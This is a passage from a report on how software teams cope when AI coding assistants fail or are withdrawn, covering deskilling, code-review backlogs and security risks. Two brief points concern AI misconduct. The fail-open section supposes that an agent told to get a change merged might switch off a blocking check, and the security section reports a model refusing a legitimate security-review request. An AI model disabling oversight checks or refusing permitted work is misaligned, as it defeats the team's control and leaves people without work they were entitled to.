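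Other ways of coping have become weaker too. A VPN could get an Italian developer back into ChatGPT, but it doesn't help when the provider's servers are down or the provider has withdrawn a model everywhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that people began to use forums such as Stack Overflow less after ChatGPT appeared, so newer problems may have fewer human answers online. And because assistants now make fewer mistakes, any benefit to beginners from losing one has probably shrunk. These changes suggest that losing an agent in 2026 would reduce output more than the Italian ban did, though they don't show how much more. But developers also have more alternative providers than in 2023, which could reduce the loss for a team that has prepared one.

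No comparable study of the outages and withdrawals of 2026 seems to have appeared. The outage of 29 September would be a good subject, because researchers could compare developers who mainly use Claude Code with those who mainly use Codex. They would need hourly records, since the fault lasted less than an hour for most people. They would also have to follow the rest of the day to see whether developers caught up in the evening, and merges could take longer to recover if changes were waiting for review. To measure quality better than the Italian study did, researchers would have to count how much of the code written during the outage the teams reversed or repaired over the next several months.

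## Do developers lose the ability to work without AI?

Programmers who let an AI model write unfamiliar code for them learn less about it, according to the most direct experiment so far. It is much less certain that experienced developers forget what they already knew. Michels and colleagues found no study that followed developers long enough to tell whether their understanding recovers when they go back to working without AI, keeps declining for years, or settles at a lower level.

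The word "deskilling" can cover three different losses. Suppose the online shop's invoice export crashes while the team's AI assistant is down. Maria used to trace such faults by hand, but her skill has decayed after two years without practice, and she is now slow. Tom joined last year and has always pasted error messages into an agent, so he never acquired the skill. Priya is an excellent debugger, but she doesn't know this part of the code because an agent wrote it in the spring and she has never read it.

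Maria needs practice, while Tom needs teaching and time to make mistakes and fix them himself. Priya needs to read the code or talk to someone who has; a debugging course would not help her. A manager who assumes all three have the same problem will probably choose the wrong remedy for at least one of them.

### How people stop checking

Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that operators get the least practice in the skills they need when automation fails. In software, developers who let an agent fix every ordinary bug get less practice at debugging, but they still have to fix the bugs the agent can't, and all bugs during an outage.

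Automation bias and complacency can make this worse. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over evidence that contradicts it. If an assistant attributes a crash to the database, a developer with this bias may keep searching there even though the error log points to the export code. Complacency is assuming that all is well without knowing whether it is, so a complacent developer doesn't open the log.

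Neither habit is a loss of skill, since someone who could easily find the fault may still not look for it. But people who stop checking also stop practising, so years of complacency can lead to a real loss of skill.

Some evidence suggests that biased judgement is common when developers work with AI. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that classed 48.8% of programmers' actions in AI-assisted work as biased. That figure covers 15 categories of bias, so a team can't use it to estimate how often its developers wrongly trust AI.

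### An accounting firm that removed its software

The closest precedent for losing a coding assistant comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe that removed a program its accountants had relied on for seven years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe the case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, using pseudonyms for the firm (AccComp) and its employees.

AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies with many buildings and machines. These assets lose value each year, and accountants record the loss as depreciation. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return. Someone has to track the difference every year, and if it builds up without correction, it is hard to trace.

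Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. Then AccComp bought a specialised program that calculated the depreciation, accounted for changes in the law and produced finished tax reports. It worked almost perfectly, and questions from the tax office, once routine, nearly stopped.

The accountants gradually stopped checking the program's reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked a question, an accountant called Mary pasted in the program's suggested answer. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. AccComp had put one employee in charge of attending outside training and teaching the others. Amy, another accountant, remembered often tuning out during the internal sessions. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself", she told the researchers.

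In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced the program with a general accounting system because they wanted the whole company on one platform. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old program. The new system had no functions for this kind of work, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The employee in charge of training disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, the tax office and AccComp's clients began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because the old program had always done it and the accountants hadn't known the step existed. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors and produce correct tax reports.

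The accountants finished their work and sent it out with a step missing, which may be the most worrying part of the case for a software team. A developer who has become slow knows it and can ask for help or more time. But if an agent has always added the check that customers can open only their own invoices, a developer who writes the next page by hand might leave it out without ever having known about it, and the team's output would look normal that week.

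### How the accountants recovered

The accountants asked for the automation back, but the managers thought people should have this knowledge rather than leave it to software. So the accountants studied old client records, worked backwards from spreadsheets to see how the program had reached its figures, read the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp ran workshops on real cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The company then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again.

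That is a long time compared with most AI service failures. A team that lost a model for 19 days, as Fable 5's customers did, would have it back long before anyone had relearned much. Relearning can help if a model is withdrawn permanently, but during a short withdrawal the team has only the skills it already had.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop. People rely on the software, become complacent, pay less attention and lose skill. The task then seems harder, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. The company is in a loop too, because good results remove the obvious reason to insist on training. This explanation fits the interviews well and would explain why nobody noticed the loss for seven years. In an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) argue that such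 a loss can stay hidden as long as the automation works.

The evidence is limited because the researchers relied on 25 interviews with 16 people and didn't test anyone's skills. Only four of the 16 had lost skills themselves, and they were describing the past from memory. The case also mixes losing skills with never learning them. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, knew the work much more deeply than Amy and Mary, who arrived around the same time as the program and never mastered the difficult cases.

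Removing the software may have been the real mistake. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He could be right, because seven years of saved labour may well have been worth more than two difficult years, but the researchers calculated neither the savings nor the losses.

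Coding assistants also differ from AccComp's program in that they still make mistakes that developers see and correct. Correcting them is a kind of practice. As assistants improve, developers will get less of it and will be in a position more like the accountants'.

### What 52 programmers learned with and without AI

The AccComp interviews can't separate the effect of automation from everything else that happened at the firm, but an experiment can, at least over a short period. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before.

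The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. It had access to the programmer's code and could write a complete solution on request. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group scored about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as people often say. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is large for such a short task.

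The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

The gap was largest on debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught people how Trio works, which is plausible because several of the errors came from misusing features that the quiz covered. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

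### Different ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
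| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the programmers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So the whole gap between programmers with and without AI came from people who had handed the writing or debugging to the AI. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the scores.

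These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may have been more curious or able, and might have done well anyway. The experiment gives strong evidence about the effect of having an assistant, but only a promising hint about how best to use one.

### Why this isn't evidence of forgetting

Nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the quiz, given right after the tasks, measured what people had just learned and could not show skill loss. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test developers on something they already knew, let some of them use AI for months, and then test everyone again.

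Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. Farrag cites the experiment as evidence that novices show "measurable skill atrophy", which suggests that they lost a skill they once had. A team can reasonably conclude from the experiment that developers who delegate their first project in a new library may not be able to maintain it alone, but not that someone with ten years of Python experience is forgetting the language.

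One of the pilot studies comes closer to testing whether skills decay. Shen and Tamkin gave similar tasks to 20 people who wrote Python at least once a week. Only 60% of those without AI finished in time, compared with 90% of those with it. Several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python, such as formatting text or handling errors. The results can't show whether years of AI help caused this, because there is no record of how well the same people would have done before they had AI.

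In two earlier pilots, about 35% of the group without AI secretly used it anyway in the first, and around 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. They were online workers who may have wanted to finish quickly, so this is weak evidence that people can't manage without AI, as is METR's trouble recruiting volunteers.

The experiment used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, because agent users spend less time working out what to ask.

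### Surveys of worry and tests of skill

Much of the other evidence from 2026 concerns what developers fear. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June, and 73.0% agreed that AI-assisted development might harm collaboration, learning or skill growth. The question combined all three, so the answers don't show how many respondents worried about skills in particular. Some also said that AI had helped them learn.

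Developers may be poor judges of their own abilities. Farrag describes a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. They were 19% slower with the tools but still believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at assessing themselves. Someone who misjudges their speed that badly could also miss a loss of skill or believe in one that hasn't happened.

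It is hard to establish cause and effect from surveys. Michels and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research study of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Trusting the tool may have led them to think less critically, or people who dislike checking things may be quicker to trust it.

Tests of skill are rarer, and the largest ones don't involve programmers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but they later scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without AI. (The match with Shen and Tamkin's 17 is a coincidence.)

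The same review describes a 968-person trial with the roles reversed, in which participants practised empathetic conversation while an AI model assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, which is a large gain. This result, like the differences among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, suggests that people learn when they do the work and the AI comments on it. That may also help explain why customer-support staff kept some of their gains when their assistant failed.

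*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for signs of AI use in how people practise. It finds that practice styles differ between cohorts of learners in a way consistent with AI help, and that the difference doesn't come from established users taking up AI. These findings describe a change in habits, but they don't show that AI caused it or that anyone became less skilled.

AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the subject, although those conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. A keyword search can miss relevant work, and researchers in other fields do study deskilling, but the result helps explain why the question is still open for developers.

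### Code that nobody on the team knows

A team can keep all its general skills and still be unable to repair its own product. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "knowledge debt", which builds up when an agent changes code in ways the developer doesn't fully understand. The gap in understanding becomes a problem later, when someone has to work out without help what the code does.

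Michels and colleagues warn that this could slowly turn a program that passes all its tests on the day of release into a system that nobody in the company can read, change or debug without AI. They don't measure how often this happens, but they cite one heavy user of agents who doesn't stop to read what the agents write.

Teams have always inherited code from people who left, and some of it was bad. Borg and colleagues found no clear sign that AI-assisted code is harder to extend for developers who didn't write it, so the greater danger is probably the amount of code. Assuming a careful reader covers 200 lines an hour, a team whose agents add 5,000 lines a week would need 25 hours a week just to read them.

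A team can also lose the reasons behind its code. Mehra and colleagues point out that an agent's record of its work can contain the options it considered and the points where it was unsure. Nobody can recover these from the finished code. Saving a short explanation with each change would preserve some of them, if the team can still read it when the AI provider is down.

Mehra and colleagues have built a prototype that tries to teach developers as they work. It follows what Claude Code changes and why, picks out an idea the developer may not know, and asks about it in a side panel. If the answer reveals a gap, the tool offers a short lesson and then checks again. The developer can leave this until a convenient moment. The researchers haven't yet tested whether anyone learns from it. The prototype runs on an OpenAI model and monitors Anthropic's Claude Code, so an outage at either company would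 interrupt it, but developers would keep whatever they had learned.

Claude Code has a learning mode that leaves small pieces of the program for the developer to write, and ChatGPT has a study mode that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. According to Michels and colleagues, no one has evaluated whether either mode closes the gap in understanding.

Of the three losses, ignorance of the codebase is the easiest to make up for with another AI model. If only one provider has failed, a developer can ask a different company's model to explain the code, though someone still has to judge whether the explanation is right.

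### Will these skills still matter as AI improves?

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive handwriting, which typing replaced, and changing gears by hand. Michels and colleagues report that the best AI score on successive versions of a standard test of repairing real software rose from about 2% to 95% in roughly thirty months. If an assistant can fix nearly every bug, a developer might do better to spend the time on design or talking to customers.

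This argument is good for ordinary days but weaker for outages, because a better model is no more useful than a poor one when nobody can reach it. AccComp's program was excellent, which was a large part of why the accountants stopped thinking about the work.

Even so, a team shouldn't preserve every skill regardless of how much time it takes. Suppose that practising without AI for one hour a week lets a developer work at 60% of normal output during an outage, while someone out of practice would manage 30%. Each hour of practice loses 0.4 hours of output, or 20 hours over a 50-week year. At 99% uptime, outages take up about 20 working hours a year. The practised developer would get six more hours of normal work done in that time, far less than the 20 hours lost to practice.

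In a long withdrawal of six working weeks, or 240 hours, the practised developer would do 72 more hours of work than the unpractised one. The weekly hour of practice would then break even if the yearly chance of such a withdrawal were about one in five. All these inputs are guesses, and a team with a second provider ready would gain much less from the practice. But on these figures, short outages alone seem a poor reason to keep every developer in practice at every task.

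The hours are also not equally valuable. Since new features can wait during a failure, the team needs only a fairly short list of skills:

- **Knowing how the system fits together.** Someone has to know which part handles payments and what else will break if it changes.
- **Debugging.** Someone has to get from an error message to its cause.
- **Reading code.** Someone has to judge whether a proposed repair is safe.
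- **Undoing a release.** Returning to the last working version may restore the service without any new code.

Remembering a command's exact syntax matters less because developers can look it up. Shen and Tamkin also expect this knowledge to become less important, although their pilot suggests that looking things up can take valuable minutes. Debugging is the most worrying item on the list because their AI users fell furthest behind on it.

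Developers also need most of these skills while the AI is running. Someone who can debug and read code has a better chance of noticing that an assistant has silently got worse, or that its neat explanation of a crash is wrong. So practice has some value even in a year without a serious failure, and the calculation above leaves out that value.

At least two people need to know each essential part of the system this well, though not every developer needs to know every part. AccComp relied on one employee to keep up with the rules, and that employee left just after the company stopped using the software.

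## What happens to code review when AI tools stop working?

A team that loses its AI reviewer but keeps its coding agents can build up a queue of unreviewed changes within a day, while a team that loses both at the same time may have no queue until the tools come back. Nobody appears to have measured code review during an AI outage, so these conclusions are based on arithmetic and on studies of teams whose tools were working.

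### What people and AI reviewers look for

AI reviewers mostly comment on the code itself, while people also ask why the change exists. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. People did this too, but they also asked about the author's reasons, requested tests and explained how the project works. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists onboarding, team awareness and governance among the other purposes of review.

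AI reviewers seem especially weak at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. About 25% of human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of AI comments. When three AI reviewers examined changes that people had already reviewed, they raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns those people had raised. The gap may be smaller for ordinary code, where reviewers have clearer reasons to call something wrong.

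Studies disagree about what AI reviewers focus on. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) report from Meta that AI reviewers focus on style and best practices and neglect correctness, security and performance. But the four tools in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) raised design, documentation and maintainability much less often than human reviewers did. What a team loses when its AI reviewer stops working therefore depends partly on which tool it was using.

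People have also changed what they check. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). (Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.) Of those asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This division of labour is sensible while both people and AI are reviewing. If the AI reviewer stops, though, a small fault such as a wrong date comparison in an invoice export may go unnoticed, because people have grown used to leaving such details to the AI. They also lose help understanding the code, since 79% of those who used AI for review used it to understand the pull request.

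### More changes, and usually larger ones

The most detailed record comes from one software company, whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers until April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

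Companies that sell measurement software also report larger pull requests with AI. Pearson found that a quarter of AI-assisted pull requests at LinearB's customers had more than about 400 lines, while a quarter of unassisted ones had more than 157. In Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), the average pull request grew by 51% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Both companies gain if managers worry about this problem, and LinearB also sells AI code review.

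A project can merge far more pull requests without each one getting larger. In *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) studied two open-source projects in which monthly merged pull requests rose about 18-fold and 21-fold. The median size hardly changed, and recent pull requests typically added around 20 lines. However, many more people were contributing by then, and the study has no comparison group.

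### Longer waits and thinner reviews

According to Pearson, AI-generated pull requests wait more than 16 hours on average for a review to start, compared with about 3.3 hours for unassisted ones. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) puts waits of more than 16 hours in its weakest band, the bottom 40% of organisations. Faros found the median wait for a first review rose by 157% as AI use increased.

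The evidence conflicts on whether reviewers get through AI-generated changes faster than human ones. Pearson's figures show that they do, but He et al. found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The second comparison is fairer because it sets each change against others by the same author in the same month and adjusts for size.

At one company, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Entelligence's *Token Maxxing Is Making Engineering Teams Slower* (2026) reports that 48.5% of pull requests were approved in under an hour. Entelligence sells AI code review, and quick approval may be reasonable for a two-line change. Faros found a 31% increase in changes merged without any review, but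 it doesn't give the starting level, and the figure is not the share of changes that went unreviewed.

Whether thinner review has let more faults through is less clear. He et al. found that reversals of merged changes stayed flat as a share of all pull requests. Entelligence found that weekly reversals among its customers rose from 10 to a peak of 37 between February and May 2026, while pull requests grew by a factor of 2.6. At that rate, reversals would have reached 26. Chance could explain much of the difference between 26 and 37, because the starting week had only 10 reversals and the comparison uses the single worst week.

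Faros reports the most alarming figure, a 243% rise in incidents per pull request, along with a 58% rise in monthly incidents and a 16% rise in pull requests merged per developer. These figures are inconsistent unless teams shrank dramatically, because incidents per pull request should have risen by less than 58%. Faros may have averaged different groups of teams. The 58% rise is easier to believe, but it doesn't show that poor review was the cause.

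### Losing the author, the reviewer or both

Suppose a team receives 60 pull requests a day. It can review 65 a day with AI help and 30 without it, and people working without coding agents open 20 a day. Then some or all of the AI tools fail for two days.

| What fails | New pull requests a day | Reviews possible a day | Queue after two days | Pull requests delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
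| The coding agents | 20 | 65 | 0 | 80 |
| Both | 20 | 30 | 0 | 80 |

When only the reviewer fails, 30 more changes arrive each day than the team can review. After the reviewer returns, the team has room for just five extra reviews a day, so clearing the queue of 60 takes 12 days. In general,

recovery time = D × (a − h) / (c − a)

where D is the length of the outage in days, a is the number of arrivals a day, h is what people can review without AI, and c is the normal capacity. The small gap between c and a does most of the damage. If colleagues from another team could handle five more reviews a day, recovery would take six days instead of 12.

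Once the AI reviewer is back, even a new pull request with 60 others ahead of it waits a little less than one working day for its review to start. An urgent repair can go to the front of the queue.

When both tools fail, people can review 30 changes a day and only 20 arrive, so no queue forms and reviewers have time for ten older changes each day. But the team has put off 80 pull requests. If the agents produce all of them in the first two days after the outage, 100 changes arrive each day and the queue reaches 70. Clearing it takes another 14 days, so the team is behind for 16 days in total, longer than if it had lost only the AI reviewer. Releasing the delayed work at five extra changes a day would avoid the queue but also take 16 days. If half of the delayed work is no longer worth doing, dropping it would cut this to eight days.

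Losing only the coding agents leads to the same 80 delayed changes. It also holds up pull requests already under review, because the agent that wrote them usually makes the corrections too. Zhong and colleagues found that people exchanged about 12% more rounds of comments on agent-written code than on human-written code. During an outage, the person who submitted the change has to answer those comments without help.

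Teams that use one provider to write and review code are likely to lose both functions in an outage. This seems to be the usual arrangement when agents review agents' code. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the reviewing agent had written the code itself in 94% of such cases. The two functions can recover at different times, however. On 13 November, Anthropic's code reviews were still running late after Claude Code had returned to normal, so some teams would have been able to write code with AI again before their reviews were back on schedule.

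When an outage stops both AI coding and AI review tools, open-source projects see less of a drop in incoming changes than in-house teams do, because strangers using other providers keep sending them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 26% of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem.

### How much reviewing capacity would a team really lose?

The drop from 65 reviews to 30 is invented and may be too steep. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) found that open-source maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer. If losing the tool only reversed that gain, capacity in the example would fall from 65 to 59, and a two-day failure would leave a queue of two.

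The company that He and colleagues studied relies more heavily on AI review. Nearly a third of its pull requests had no human review by the end of the study, so requiring human review for all of them would give its reviewers 47% more pull requests to review. If the team in the example relied on AI to the same degree, its capacity would fall to about 44 pull requests a day. The queue would reach 32 pull requests and take a little over six days to clear.

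Two studies suggest that losing AI review may cause even less disruption. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up, though heavy workloads may have pushed them to adopt it. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve, and that the comments became less relevant as their number grew. A team whose AI reviewer posts many irrelevant comments might finish reviews faster without it.

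Many developers have AI check their changes before they ask a colleague to look. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers found this early check the most helpful remedy. If it stops working, pull requests will arrive with more mistakes just as reviewers have less help finding them. Xu and colleagues found that Copilot's reviewer sped up merging most for small changes, so an outage might slow simple fixes more than large features.

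### Should the check fail open or fail closed?

Many teams set up their code host to block a merge until certain checks pass. If AI review is one of them, the team has to decide what happens when it can't run. The check can fail open, which lets the change merge without AI review, or fail closed, which blocks the merge until AI review is working again.

Failing closed keeps unreviewed code away from customers, but an outage at the AI provider then stops every release, including the repair for a broken checkout page. Failing open lets releases continue but postpones review. If the team in the example lets through every change its people can't get to, after two days it will have merged 60 unreviewed changes, which it must still review while customers are using them. Faults in those changes may not show up quickly. In Entelligence's data, half of the reversals came more than five days after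 the merge, when most outages would be long over.

The better choice depends on whether a person also reviews the change. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request. A team with this rule can let its AI check fail open because a person still reviews every change. The company StrongDM, by contrast, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." If the AI check failed, a team with that rule would have to stop merging or release unchecked code.

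Faros recommends that every change pass a human or AI review, with people reserved for the riskiest code. He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Neither discusses outages, but their advice extends to them easily. The online shop could adopt rules like these:

| Change | Rule while the AI reviewer is down |
|---|---|
| Wording on a help page | One person approves it |
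| The invoice export | One person reads every line, and the AI reviewer checks it later |
| Login, payments or customer data | It waits, or two people who know the code approve it |
| Repair for a fault that has closed the shop | The on-call engineer and one other person approve it, with a full review the next day |

Security scanners need their own rules. A team should also test how its AI check behaves when the model refuses a request, because software that treats any reply as a finished review will unintentionally let unreviewed code through.

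Somebody must be able to override a blocked check at any hour. The author of the change shouldn't be able to do this alone, and a coding agent shouldn't be able to do it at all, because an agent told to get a change merged might turn off the check. The team could let the on-call engineer and two senior developers approve overrides, except for their own changes. Each override should expire after a few hours, or the check may stay off for months. The team also needs a list of everything it merged while the check was off.

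Some teams may not need to block merges during an outage. Entelligence found that its customers merged 52.7% of the changes its tool had flagged as high-risk. A team that routinely merges flagged changes would gain little by stopping work until the tool is available again.

### Reviewing code that nobody can explain

A reviewer who doesn't understand a change normally asks its author. That works badly if an agent wrote the code and the person who submitted it never read it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 24% of developers said that at least half the time they met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change. 49% said this happened more often than before AI, and 26% said it happened less often. 44% said authors now discussed designs with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed, so the review may be the first time anyone else hears of the design.

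In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) quote a reviewer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". They had searched forums for the phrase "AI slop", so complaints were to be expected. Code that nobody has read before review would be much harder to handle in an outage, because the submitter could no longer pass the reviewer's questions to the agent.

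The safest response is often to leave the change unmerged. Most AI-generated pull requests at LinearB's customers don't merge within 30 days anyway, so closing the ones that nobody can explain may be the easiest way to shorten the queue. Developers in Baltes and colleagues' study also suggested that authors walk reviewers through their changes in person, and that teams refuse pull requests over 500 lines.

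Passing tests are weak reassurance, because an agent that misunderstood the task may also have written the tests. If the change can't wait, the reviewer could run the old and new versions on the same data and compare the results. For the invoice export, that might mean producing last month's invoices with both versions and checking that only the entries for the 31st differ.

One manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks his team to write a plan explaining each design and keep it with the change, where reviewers could still read it during an outage.

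## What new security risks does losing the assistant create?

When a team loses its AI assistant, any security work the assistant was doing stops too. People can add to the risk by pasting code into a personal account, installing a backup in a hurry or merging a pile of delayed changes. In the table, "observed" means this has happened when people lost an AI service, and "related evidence" means something similar has happened in other circumstances.

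| After the assistant is lost | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI stops looking for flaws and repairing them | Observed, but without documented harm |
| Staff turn to unapproved tools, or to fake ones | Related evidence |
| The backup model writes less secure code | Related evidence, from benchmarks |
| Backup software exposes the team's keys | Related evidence |
| The team merges unchecked changes to catch up | Only plausible |

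### When AI stops looking for flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a preview of its Mythos model to search their own code for vulnerabilities. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That averages roughly 25 a week for each organisation.

Ten days after publishing that figure, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to comply with the government's order. An organisation that lost all such help for two weeks would have been late in finding about 50 serious flaws. The actual effect was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other models kept working and the first weeks of a search tend to find the easiest flaws.

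About 100 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). But they also called these models "not uniquely good" at finding vulnerabilities, SC Media reported. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, among others, could do the code review at the centre of the dispute.

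They listed the substitutes to show that the order wouldn't stop attackers, but the list also implies that defenders could use those substitutes. Both of their claims can be true if the best model finds some flaws that the others miss, but in that case defenders lost less than the letter's tone suggests.

Ordinary Fable 5 customers may have had even less security help to lose. Stan reports that when Amazon's researchers asked the model to review code for security issues, it initially refused. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who runs Luta Security, still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" after access returned. A team can therefore regain access to its model and still get little help with security.

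Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warning that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people into less transparent workarounds. The article doesn't document a breach or a late patch. Fortune (2026) reported that some "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" got clearance to use Mythos 5 again after only about two weeks.

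The search for flaws continued. By October, Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 of them, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That total doesn't show how many flaws stayed open longer because of the June shutdown.

### How long can a security scan wait?

Many teams use AI for the more routine job of scanning each new change. Suppose a team keeps merging while its AI scan is down, and v of its changes each day contain a flaw that the scan would have caught at once. If the outage lasts D days and the scan catches up immediately afterwards, the average flaw stays open for an extra D/2 days. The total is

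extra exposure = v × D² / 2

measured in flaw-days, where one flaw left open for one day counts as one. With a flaw every two days, v is 0.5. A one-day outage then adds only 0.25 flaw-days, but a 19-day withdrawal adds about 90. The withdrawal is 19 times as long and creates 361 times as much exposure.

A team can reasonably let changes through without an AI scan for an afternoon, provided it scans them later. After a day or so, it should hold back its riskiest changes until another tool or a qualified person has checked them. Scanners that don't use AI should stay compulsory throughout.

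The team also has to know that the scan is down. When GitHub's standard security scan failed to start on 20 April, developers saw no error. A team can guard against this by blocking merges when the scan result is missing, as well as when the scan finds a problem.

### Personal accounts and fake downloads

A developer whose company assistant is down can open a free account with another provider in a minute and paste the invoice code into it. The company then has no record of what the developer shared and perhaps no contract covering it. The provider also receives any database password in the code.

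Even without an outage, many people use AI at work through personal accounts or unapproved tools. The security company Netskope found that 47% of people who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts (TechCentral.ie, 2026). In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval. In a survey covered by the Journal of Accountancy, three-quarters of those who used unapproved tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive information, most often employee data, customer data and internal documents.

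The closest evidence about an outage comes from BlackFog's (2026) survey of 2,000 people, 34% of whom said they used free versions of company-approved tools. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if they had no approved option. An outage temporarily puts people in that position. But these are opinions, and Netskope, Okta and BlackFog all sell security products. None of the surveys was specifically about developers during an outage. The jump in Italian searches for VPNs during the ChatGPT ban is better evidence that people look for a way around a shutdown, though it doesn't show how much company data they shared.

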